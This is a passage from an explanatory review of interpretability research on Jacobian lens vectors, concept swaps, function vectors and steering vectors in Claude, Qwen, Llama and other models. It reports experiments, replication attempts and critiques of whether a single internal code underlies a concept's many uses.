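Two-hop questions avoid this, because the model has to infer the concept. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its lens vector is active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped spider for ant, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried 50 such prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the swap in 54 percent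 of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The method also worked on at least one prompt where the model was planning ahead. Asked to complete a rhyme for "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". At the start of that line, "fight" was already active in the lens. After a swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit changed both the rhyme and the word before it.

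These experiments show that lens vectors affect more kinds of tasks, but they usually test each concept in only one way. The spider vector changed an answer about legs, and the fight vector changed a line of verse. The results support the method that produces the vectors more strongly than the claim that many uses share a single vector. To test that claim, the researchers would need to swap spider for ant and also ask what the animal eats or whether it is an insect, without naming it.

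### Does the vector already contain the answer?

A two-hop swap could succeed even if the model doesn't use the swapped-in concept to work out the answer. If the lens vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6", swapping in "ant" also adds a little of the "6" vector, and that might be enough to make the model say "6".

Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the unspoken concept with swapping the answers directly, applying each swap over different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the concept swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This fits a computation in which the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has, since an edit to the animal has to come before the lookup.

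Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a subtler version of the objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which contains responses Anthropic requested from outside researchers. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. If so, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could separately identify a general Frenchness and the need for a capital, then add the two. Swapping France for China would change the answer, even though no later step had looked up the capital of a country. Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude because the two swaps work at different depths. If both vectors merely represented Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally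 well at the same layers.

This could also explain the country results in the 192 trials, since languages and continents might have the same additive structure as capitals. The researchers report the depth comparison for the two-hop prompts but not for those trials.

Another experiment makes it less likely that lens vectors simply make the model output the associated words. The researchers told the model that someone might have placed a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. While the model was reading the question, they added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning". In most trials the model named the concept when its reply got to reporting the thought. The word didn't appear earlier in the reply, so the vector's effect depended on what the model was doing.

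They also obtained directions for the unspoken concepts in a different way. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged the activations on a set of other prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. Subtracting the average over all the concepts gave a probe direction, which they divided into a component inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. They then swapped each part separately:

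| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The probe's J-space component | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

Swapping the small J-space component worked as well as swapping the original lens vectors, and more than twice as often as swapping the rest of the probe. The last row helps explain why swapping the rest still worked 28 percent of the time. It evidently caused later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, because most of the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented this.

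Testing a second edit, made in a different way, guards against a flaw in the first, as argued in the last section. This experiment is a partial test of that kind. The probe came from averages and the lens vectors from derivatives, and the probe's J-space component had the same effect as the lens vectors. But the two aren't fully independent, because the researchers used the lens vectors to decide which part of the probe to keep.

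### Replications on open-weight models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights anyone can download. They computed the lens from 25 passages instead of a thousand, a change the original paper had found to make little difference. Dehaene and colleagues report that the results were mixed. When the model was asked to name something it had chosen, swapping that item for another had a weak but positive effect. Experiments on misspelled words and on questions in other languages replicated, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks this may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

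The two-hop result is the most important one here. Swapping the unspoken concept had some effect on Qwen, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. We would expect this if the concept vector acted partly as a weaker version of the answer vector. Nanda attributes the result to the questions Qwen could manage, which were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris that are related by simple addition. He still considers the paper's core claims replicated. But the check that ruled out the answer being hidden in the concept vector in Claude didn't rule it out in Qwen, and the experiments he lists don't include the test of one swap on many questions.

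In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) ran a version of that test on five open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. They edited one layer at a time and checked whether the new word entered the model's ten most likely outputs and the old one left. Averaged over all layers, the lens swaps scored between 1.3 and 4.1 out of 100. These scores aren't comparable with the much higher rate of 76 successes in 192 trials, because Gurnee and colleagues edited a whole band of layers at once, while the *iLens* average includes early and late layers where the lens vectors may have little effect.

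The same researchers tested an editing method of their own, which scored higher on every model. On Qwen3.5-9B it reached 26.3, compared with 4.1 for the lens swap. It runs part of the model in isolation, so that a chosen activation can influence the output but the earlier text can do so only through that activation. It then finds the gradient g of a word's log-odds S with respect to the activation, and takes a single step towards a target value S*:

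h → h + (S* − S) g / (‖g‖² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One step pushes the old word's probability towards 1 percent, and another pushes the new word's towards 99 percent. The edited activation then goes back into the ordinary model.

The lens swap is weaker than the gradient method on these models, but it tests the shared-variable hypothesis more directly. The gradient method computes a new gradient for each prompt, based on what would change the output at the end of that prompt, so two questions about France can receive different edits. If both answers change, we learn that each is sensitive to some change in the activation, but not that both depend on the same direction.

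### Countries recognised from their flags

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), Huang and Wang extended the many-questions test to models that take images as well as text. They showed Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked about the country, so the prompt contained no country name to overwrite. When they swapped the single lens vectors for Canada and Australia, the model called the Canadian flag Australian but still gave the capital as Ottawa, a failure they would have missed if they had asked only whose flag it was.

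The researchers changed more answers by using more directions for each country. They took the difference between the model's activation for one country and its average over others, then chose lens vectors one at a time, each time picking the one that best matched what remained of the difference. For Canada, the 25 chosen vectors include "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". The researchers then ran the model on the other country's flag with the same question, and copied over the part of the activation that lay along both countries' vectors. This edit changed the answer about the capital to Canberra as well.

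When the same procedure was used to change Ireland to Tunisia, four of six answers changed correctly. The capital went from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND, but the internet domain and calling code came out wrong. Across 51 pairs of countries and seven questions, the larger sets of vectors changed most answers to the intended ones, though they were less reliable for calling codes. Huang and Wang repeated the test on nine models from three families. In every model, sets of 25 vectors changed more answers on average than sets limited to forms of the country's name.

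One reason to be cautious about treating this as a stronger version of the France and China result is that a set of 25 vectors may well contain several separate codes, which could change several answers even if the model had no shared code for the country. Larger sets do change more answers, as this explanation predicts, but that would also happen if a single name vector captured only part of one shared code. Editing the vectors in smaller groups and checking whether each group affects one question or all of them would help distinguish these explanations.

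The copied values also depend on the question, although the set of vectors stays fixed. To change the model's answer about the capital, the researchers copy values from a run in which the model is working out the capital of Tunisia. By the later layers, that activation may already partly represent "Tunis". The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out the answer words when choosing vectors, but lens vectors overlap, so part of the answer could still lie along the ones they kept. The original swap avoids this problem because it only rearranges what is already in the activation.

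They also tested whether the model needs the component they edited. For the capital question, they replaced the image with a plain grey one, which left the model unable to answer, and then restored the country component from the original run. With 35 vectors, this recovered about 85 percent of the answers. In the opposite test, they kept the flag but replaced its country component with the one from the grey image. Only 15 percent of examples passed both tests, meaning that restoring the component recovered the answer and replacing it removed the answer. The component is often enough to produce the capital, but the model usually has another way to produce it. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the model keeps the country only in the edited vectors.

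The effect of a swap also depends on its position in the prompt. Huang and Wang describe a 2026 study in which Zahedi and colleagues used two-hop questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state or country. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name changed the answer more often. Huang and Wang also cite work by Kawada and Kellis in which the J-space component seemed to matter less than the rest. Kawada and Kellis gave Llama and Qwen models a suggested answer, which the models sometimes accepted. Swapping the J-space component between runs that accepted it and runs that didn't left the acceptance rate unchanged, while swapping the remainder reduced it. The 61 and 28 percent in the table above may therefore be specific to the kind of reasoning that two-hop questions require.

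### Concepts with longer names

The Jacobian lens produces one vector per token, so it has no vector for a name that the model splits into several tokens. "Tchaikovsky" begins with the token "tch", and swapping the vector for "tch" doesn't swap the composer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their failed swaps.

They tried a different way of making vectors for longer words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that led up to w and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages to get μ_w, subtracted the average μ over all words, and corrected for the directions in which activations vary most:

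t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. One prompt asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model answered "Russian". Replacing the new Tchaikovsky vector with the new Beethoven vector changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven.

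Across 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of which had names longer than one token, swaps with the original lens became much less successful as names got longer, but swaps with the new vectors did not. On single-token names, the two methods performed about equally well. Besides covering more concepts, the new vectors provide a partly independent check, because averages and derivatives are different ways of finding a concept and an error in one needn't appear in the other. Both methods still define a concept by the model's tendency to say a particular word, so they could share flaws that come from that choice. Each pair also had only one question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new vectors change several answers together.

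Huang and Wang mention another approach, the Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues (2026). This method generates candidate names from the context and the active tokens, then uses a fixed prompt to get a representation of each candidate. It can use these representations to swap concepts whose names have several tokens.

### The same concept in several languages

A concept can also have broad effects because the model uses it in several languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the computation through features, which are directions in the model's activations found by a separately trained network. Some features for smallness and for finding an opposite were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with ones for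 "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the language of the question.

Here the question is the same each time and only its language varies, unlike the edit that changes a country's capital, language and continent. It is still a good test of whether an edit simply promotes a particular word, because raising the score of the English "cold" wouldn't be expected to produce the French "froid".

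The Jacobian lens gives a similar result. When Claude had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. Using only English vectors, Gurnee and colleagues swapped these for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

Nanda is more cautious about this experiment than about the two-hop ones. He points out in Dehaene and colleagues that the vectors for a word and its translation probably overlap a good deal and differ mainly by a direction for the language. An edit that adds the English "long" would then also add some of the Chinese word. The experiment replicated on Qwen, but that doesn't remove the overlap. A better test would apply a country swap to a prompt in Chinese and ask about the continent as well as the capital, since neither answer is a translation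 of the country's name.

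## Swaps that change some uses of a concept and leave others alone

A model that has just read a page of Spanish can use that fact to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, or continue writing in Spanish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of whether one swap changes all of these uses. The swap changed some of them almost every time and had little effect on the others.

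The researchers used eight short prose passages, each in a language that the text never names. For each passage, the model had to name the language, answer questions that depend on it, continue the text, and say whether the text switches language partway through. The edit was the lens swap from the previous section, which here exchanged the passage's language with another, but only at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap from Spanish to French, the results were:

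| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

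Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed.

A vector that merely promoted words associated with France could produce "Hugo", "Bonjour" and "Franc", but we would then expect some French in the continuation too, and it stayed in fluent Spanish. That fluency also makes general disruption unlikely. The swap seems to have had something to exchange during the continuation, because the name of the language was active in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. In the 192-trial test, by contrast, the swap of number words probably failed because there was nothing to exchange.

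The question about switching languages is a limited test because the swap exchanges the amounts of the two vectors. If Spanish and French were both active at the question tokens, both would still be active afterwards. A model that only checked whether two languages were present would then answer "yes" with or without the swap. The continuation is better evidence that some uses of the language don't change with the swap.

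### The length of a line

The second experiment used text with line breaks at a regular width. To predict the next break, a model has to track roughly how many characters the current line has. Gurnee and colleagues took eleven such passages and asked the model to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. They swapped every lens number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every token position.

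For one passage, the edit changed the model's stated length from 46 to 65, close to the 66 that an exact transfer would have given. The first letter of the number's name changed from F to S, as it should for any number in the sixties. But when the model continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. In the other passages too, the edit changed the stated length and the first letter but not the line break.

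Unlike the name of the language, the count was more active in some tasks than in others. Almost no numbers appeared in the lens when the model only had to continue the text. They appeared at twenty positions when it had to state the length of the line in the example, and at more when it had to give the first letter.

This makes the unchanged line break hard to interpret. There was so little to exchange that the swap did almost nothing, and we would expect the line break to stay where it was even if the model could use a lens count to place it.

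### Two codes for the same fact

One explanation for both results is that the model stores the same fact in two forms, using the lens vectors to answer questions and some other part of the activations for routine prediction. The line breaks support this, even though the swap there had almost nothing to replace. The model broke its lines at about the right width with almost no numbers active in the lens, so it must have got the length from somewhere else.

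Other properties of text behave similarly. In a related experiment, the model read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. In the prediction task, it correctly supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not active in the lens. In the naming task, words related to "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. Gurnee and colleagues found the same contrast for verb tense, dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. For instance, the model correctly continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect did not become prominent in the lens.

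They also compared the two proposed codes directly. They told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, then recorded the activation of "python" in the lens and of a probe for Python code, after removing the part of the probe that lay along the lens vectors. They did the same for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each. The instruction to imagine typically raised the lens activation by several standard deviations but moved the probe by about one at most, whereas text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking.

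So the activations contain two signals that can vary separately. To show that the model uses the second, a researcher would have to edit it. They could swap Spanish for French along a probe direction with its lens component removed, then check whether the model continues the text in French while still naming the language as Spanish. The paper reports no such experiment.

That experiment would also address the simpler explanation that the language of a continuation is just harder to change. Every word of the passage is evidence that the next one should be Spanish. A swap strong enough to change a one-word answer may be too weak to overcome all that evidence, even if both tasks use the same code. But if one edit changed only the answer and another changed only the continuation, a difference in difficulty couldn't explain both results.

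An arithmetic example gives some further support for separate codes. When the model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it computes 21 and then 42 on the way to 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, as we would expect if the remaining steps used the new number. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to get its numbers from outside the lens vectors.

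Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey on how models store the names and traits of people and things in a text. Models store this information in one form for the entity the text is currently discussing and in another for entities it only mentioned earlier. A model can answer direct questions using information stored in the first form but not the second.

### Vectors selected for their effect on speech

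The dissociation may also reflect how the researchers found the vectors. The lens defines its vector for "French" by how much it promotes that word, so we would expect adding the vector to change the language the model names. But suppose a different direction makes the model write in French, raising the probability of "le", "une" and "avec" but not of "French". Nothing in the lens's definition would make that direction part of its vector for "French". The unchanged continuation might then reflect what the lens selects for, showing little about how the model represents languages.

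Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness raise a related concern in their contribution to Dehaene and colleagues. The lens is a method for finding vectors with large effects, so the vectors it finds could each have their effects in a different way and have little else in common. They may therefore not belong to a single system, even though they affect an unusually large number of later computations. Butlin and his co-authors still consider the findings far from trivial, because nobody could have predicted from the definition of the lens that its vectors would have this particular set of effects.

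The definition explains why the model says "French", but not why it names Victor Hugo or the franc. The first-letter question is the clearest example of an answer it doesn't explain. The lens vectors for numbers in the sixties promote those numbers as words, but the model never says a number in this task. It says "S", which it has to work out from the number.

Another experiment is even harder to explain as a push towards saying a word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a country that the sentence does *not* describe. They used 63 items that the model handled well under both instructions, then removed the lens vector for the implied concept.

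Removing the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as we would expect of a vector that promotes the word. Removing it in earlier layers barely changed the model's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. An edit of the same size that removed the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to need the early vector to identify what to avoid. If that vector only promoted "France", removing it should have made the answer rarer.

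The lens may still be biased towards speech. The researchers split independently obtained concept vectors into a part along the lens vectors and a remainder, then used each part to change which item the model said it had thought of. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Swapping the remainder worked more often on the previous section's two-hop questions, at 28 percent, even though the new answer had to rank first to count. The comparison is rough because the two experiments built their vectors differently, but it suggests that what lies outside the lens matters less for naming a concept than for reasoning with it. In both experiments, though, most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens vectors.

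How the researchers chose the vectors explains why the named language changes with the swap, and may explain why the continuation doesn't. It does not explain the answers about authors and currencies, or the failures to avoid France.

### Words that the swap did not cover

The language swap changed the activations at the question but left those at the passage alone. When the model wrote the continuation, it could still read "Spanish" from the passage through attention, perhaps even along the same lens vector. To name an author, it might instead use a summary of the passage that it had formed by the time it read the question. In that case, the model would have a single code for the language but read it at different positions for the two tasks. Position clearly matters for some swaps, as it did in Zahedi and colleagues' two-hop questions about cities.

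The obvious control is to apply the language swap to the passage as well as the question, but neither the paper's main text nor its appendix describes doing this. If the continuation then turned French, we would not need to posit a second code. If it stayed Spanish, the position of the edit would no longer be a good explanation, but the difference in difficulty could still be one.

The character-count experiment does not provide this control. Its swap covered every position in the text, but the lens vectors it exchanged were barely active. The language swap exchanged active vectors but did not cover the passage. Neither experiment shows that the model leaves a strongly active lens vector unused wherever it occurs.

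To fill the gap for line breaks, the researchers could record the lens count while the model answers the question about line length, change it from the forties to the sixties, and write it into a run where the model only has to continue the text. If the line break stayed in the same place, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't use the lens count to place it.

### The comparison with conscious processing

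Gurnee and colleagues had predicted this kind of division between the tasks from a theory of consciousness, the global neuronal workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work without our awareness, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Well-practised operations can run without the workspace. If the lens vectors play a similar role in a language model, editing them should change reports and flexible reasoning but leave routine processing alone.

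Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's main developers, discuss the result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited. They call the language swap "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists", who cannot exchange one conscious thought for another and observe the effects. They consider the result a striking match for the theory because the swap affected only "high-level non-routine behavior".

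People show comparable dissociations. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 1995 study by Aglioti and colleagues, *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, as evidence that a visual illusion can change what people see and report without necessarily changing their movements. We can't conclude from the movements that the people had no real perception of size, or from the reports that this perception guided everything they did. The parallel is loose because an illusion changes what a person sees, whereas a swap changes the model's internal activity directly. Dehaene and Naccache also say that a gap between how Claude acts and how it describes its actions is not yet sufficiently documented.

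Suggestions from Dehaene and Naccache led to new experiments. The test with France and the iron tower adapts a method from psychology in which people try to avoid giving a prompted response. Avoiding the response is supposed to require conscious control, while giving it is not. Dehaene and Naccache compare the early lens vectors to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates suppress such responses.

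They also proposed a test based on conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. According to the theory, this learning requires conscious access when the stimuli are separated by a second or two, but not when they overlap. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic study, suggested an equivalent for Claude, using sequences of words in which the first word determines the last. For example, "violin" might always lead to "river", with a varying number of other words between them. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that removing the strongest lens vectors impairs the model at longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent, even though the word pair and the edit are the same in both cases.

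None of this depends on whether Claude is conscious. The theory matters to the shared-variable hypothesis because it predicts which uses of a concept should stay the same when the concept is edited.

### Failures that follow a pattern

Suppose that a swap changes four of six answers. If nobody predicted which two would fail to change, the failures might come from a weak edit, a badly worded question or chance, and we learn little about the concept. The result is more informative if someone named the two failures in advance, because there are 15 ways to choose two tasks from six and a guess would be right one time in 15. In the character-count experiment, one of three tasks failed, so a guess would be right one time in three. The chance of guessing correctly in both experiments is one in 45, or closer to one in 18 if we count the questions about the author, greeting and currency as a single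 kind of task, as the researchers did.

A predicted pattern also changes what a failure means. In the 192-trial test, success depended mainly on the concept, which pointed to a limitation of the edit. The language experiment kept the concept and the edit the same and changed only the task. The swap was evidently strong enough to change four answers, so its failure to change the continuation more likely reflects where the model uses that code than a limitation of the edit. This narrows the shared-variable hypothesis to the claim that naming a language and reasoning about it share a code at the question tokens.

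But the pattern can only rule out explanations that predict a different one, such as luck and general disruption. Two other explanations also predict that the named language will change and the continuation won't. One is that the lens selects vectors for their effect on speech, and the other is that the model reads different positions for the two tasks. The first-letter question and the instruction to avoid France are better evidence against the first, because a simple push towards a word would have given different results.

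The credit the prediction deserves also depends on how firmly the theory implied it. Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the lens vectors when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever computation the context calls for, and bypasses them when a computation is automatic. They acknowledge that they chose tasks where this distinction seemed clear, and that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the lens vectors. Neel Nanda, in Dehaene and colleagues, accepts that the workspace idea seems to have led to useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such results after the fact. The experiments he lists from his replication on Qwen don't include either of these swaps.

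The line between automatic and flexible tasks is not sharp. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks that don't depend on the lens vectors. Completing "The capital of France is" looks like one-step recall, yet country swaps usually changed such answers. The model may use the lens vector for France when it is present but not need it, in which case swapping the vector would change the answer and removing it would not.

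The researchers also suggest defining a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the lens vectors. That may be convenient, but it would make the prediction true whatever the results. A fairer test would have people sort a large set of new tasks into automatic and flexible ones before anyone ran the swaps, and then count how often they were right.

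## Steering vectors moved between formats, tasks and models

The country and language swaps applied the same edit to different questions. Researchers can also vary the edit by building steering vectors for one concept from several kinds of prompt and checking whether they all have the same effect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson did this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) for relations between words, such as antonyms ("hot" and "cold"). The vectors with the strongest effect in one prompt format came from different attention heads than the vectors whose effect stayed the same across formats.

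### Two ways of choosing attention heads

A language model can pick up a relation from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" it answers "dirty". In 2024, Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry much of the information about which relation to apply. They called the sum of those heads' outputs a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it processes a prompt with no examples can make it apply the relation.

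To find these heads, Opiełka and colleagues used activation patching. They broke the relation in the prompt, giving the model "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", and replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

effect of a head = P("dirty" with the head's output replaced) − P("dirty" without the replacement)

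The function vector adds up the heads with the highest average scores.

The researchers built concept vectors from heads chosen by a score that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A head scores highly if its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a relation than for prompts that don't, whatever the format. The researchers used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice), or 1,050 prompts in all. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. The head's score is the correlation between these similarities and a table that has a 1 for pairs sharing a relation and a 0 for all other pairs. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring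 heads.

They did this for two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In all four models, the two lists had none of their top five heads in common and shared at most four of their top 20. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists of 100 shared 28 heads, about three times as many as expected if both lists were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads.

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for different relations within the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The same comparison gave 0.55 for concept vectors, so they also retain some information about the format.

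### Steering an answer from "salé" to "sweet"

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three examples of antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. For "salty", the model gave 49 percent probability to the first token of the French "salé" and 2 percent to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

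| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The bracket appears because answers in the multiple-choice prompts look like "(d)". The function vector carried over the format in which the earlier prompts had presented the relation, and in the multiple-choice case the format overwhelmed the relation itself. Function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations almost as likely as function vectors from French prompts did, so they may partly carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

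Among the vectors from open-ended English prompts, the function vector had the larger effect, so a test of those vectors alone would favor it. Across the seven relations, function vectors also usually had the stronger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the source of the vector. An edit selected for its strength on one readout can include anything that helps on that readout, such as the language or punctuation of the answer. Selecting for stability removes some of these features, which also weakens the edit's effect on that readout.

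The stability partly follows from how the researchers chose the heads. If a set of heads gives similar outputs in all three formats, the three concept vectors are nearly the same, and adding any of them should have nearly the same effect. But the selection doesn't determine what that effect will be. The score doesn't favour heads that promote "sweet", so the fact that the chosen heads do is informative.

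To check whether concept vectors simply promote English antonyms, the researchers wrote a Spanish version of the prompt, where the answer could be either a Spanish antonym or an English translation. The concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to answer "vivo" (alive) with "muerto" (dead). The effects were smaller than in the original test, but a vector that only promoted English antonyms shouldn't have produced them. It seems that the vector strengthens the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language.

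These experiments vary where the edit comes from much more than how the model uses the concept. In every prompt, the model has to complete a list of word pairs in which the relation already appears. When Opiełka and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt, the concept vectors had almost no effect. The vectors may be able to strengthen a relation that the model has already recognised but not to introduce one.

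The researchers also patched across formats, for instance by copying a head's average output on multiple-choice prompts into a broken open-ended prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, this again identified function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. One head's multiple-choice output raised the probability of the right open-ended answer by 23 percentage points, but the largest effect from open-ended English to multiple choice was only 2 points. So a function-vector head can help in a format that it represents quite differently. Since two nearly perpendicular vectors may still affect the same later computation, low cosine similarity is not enough to show that two formats use separate mechanisms.

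A later experiment gives some evidence that concept heads help produce the answer, even though patching did not pick them out. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, scored heads in similar ways on a task where the model completes abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They then removed the highest-scoring heads, in steps, from 17 models. On average, removing concept heads lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads, compared with up to 42.6 points more for function-vector heads. Removing either kind did more damage than random removal in all 17 models.

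Patching inserts one head's output into a prompt whose relation the researchers have destroyed, so it can miss heads that help only when the relation is intact, or heads that matter as a group. But the largest effects in the removal experiment came after the researchers had removed 12.5 percent of all heads for function vectors and 19.5 percent for concept vectors. Sets this large probably overlap, and the shared heads may account for part of the damage from removing concept heads.

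### How far other steering vectors carry over

The original work on function vectors covered only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two compress examples of a task into a vector. One of these adds a function vector to the residual stream. The other replaces the residual stream at one layer with a task vector, the whole activation from a prompt with examples. For 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, the researchers applied the vectors to prompts without examples and compared the model's accuracy with its unsteered accuracy on prompts with five examples.

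| Method | Reached half of five-example accuracy | Reached 90 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Each percentage is a share of the model-task combinations. The last two rows show best-case results, because the researchers searched for the settings that gave each combination its highest score. Even with those settings, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half of normal accuracy with a function vector.

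The models may still have the relation despite these failures. A model that can name capitals after five examples must be using some information about the task, but a vector built from a few heads may not capture it. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector for capitals did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. The failures are mainly evidence against a general claim that language models store each task in a few heads. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in model features such as number of layers and vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern.

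Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave an early warning about the more usual kind of steering vector, a difference between average activations. They worked with 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality traits and opinions, and two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each dataset, they averaged the difference in activations between the answer that expresses the trait and the answer that doesn't. They added the resulting vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the model's preference for the trait:

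preference = score of the answer with the trait − score of the answer without it

Steerability is the slope of this preference against the strength. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Steerability varied widely between inputs, and for several datasets it was negative on almost half the inputs. An average can hide this, because a vector that raises the preference by 3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half still has an average effect of +1. Some of the variation came from the answer format, even though Tan and colleagues had made the trait correspond to "A" and "B" equally often when they built the vector, which should have kept it from simply favouring one letter. For some datasets the vector worked better when the trait was option A, and for others when it was option B. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No".

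When the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait, vectors that had worked before usually still worked, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. Transfer between such prompts is easier and somewhat less informative, because the prompts may differ little in the computation that matters.

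Some of these failures are predictable before anyone steers the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual examples agree on a direction. If dᵢ is the difference in activations for one pair of examples and v is the steering vector, then

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

A low value means that few of the examples share the average's direction. Steering also worked better when the activations for the behaviour and its opposite formed well-separated groups. Neither measure identifies what the examples have in common. Examples in the same format could share a direction because of the format, much as the function vectors for different relations resembled one another within a format.

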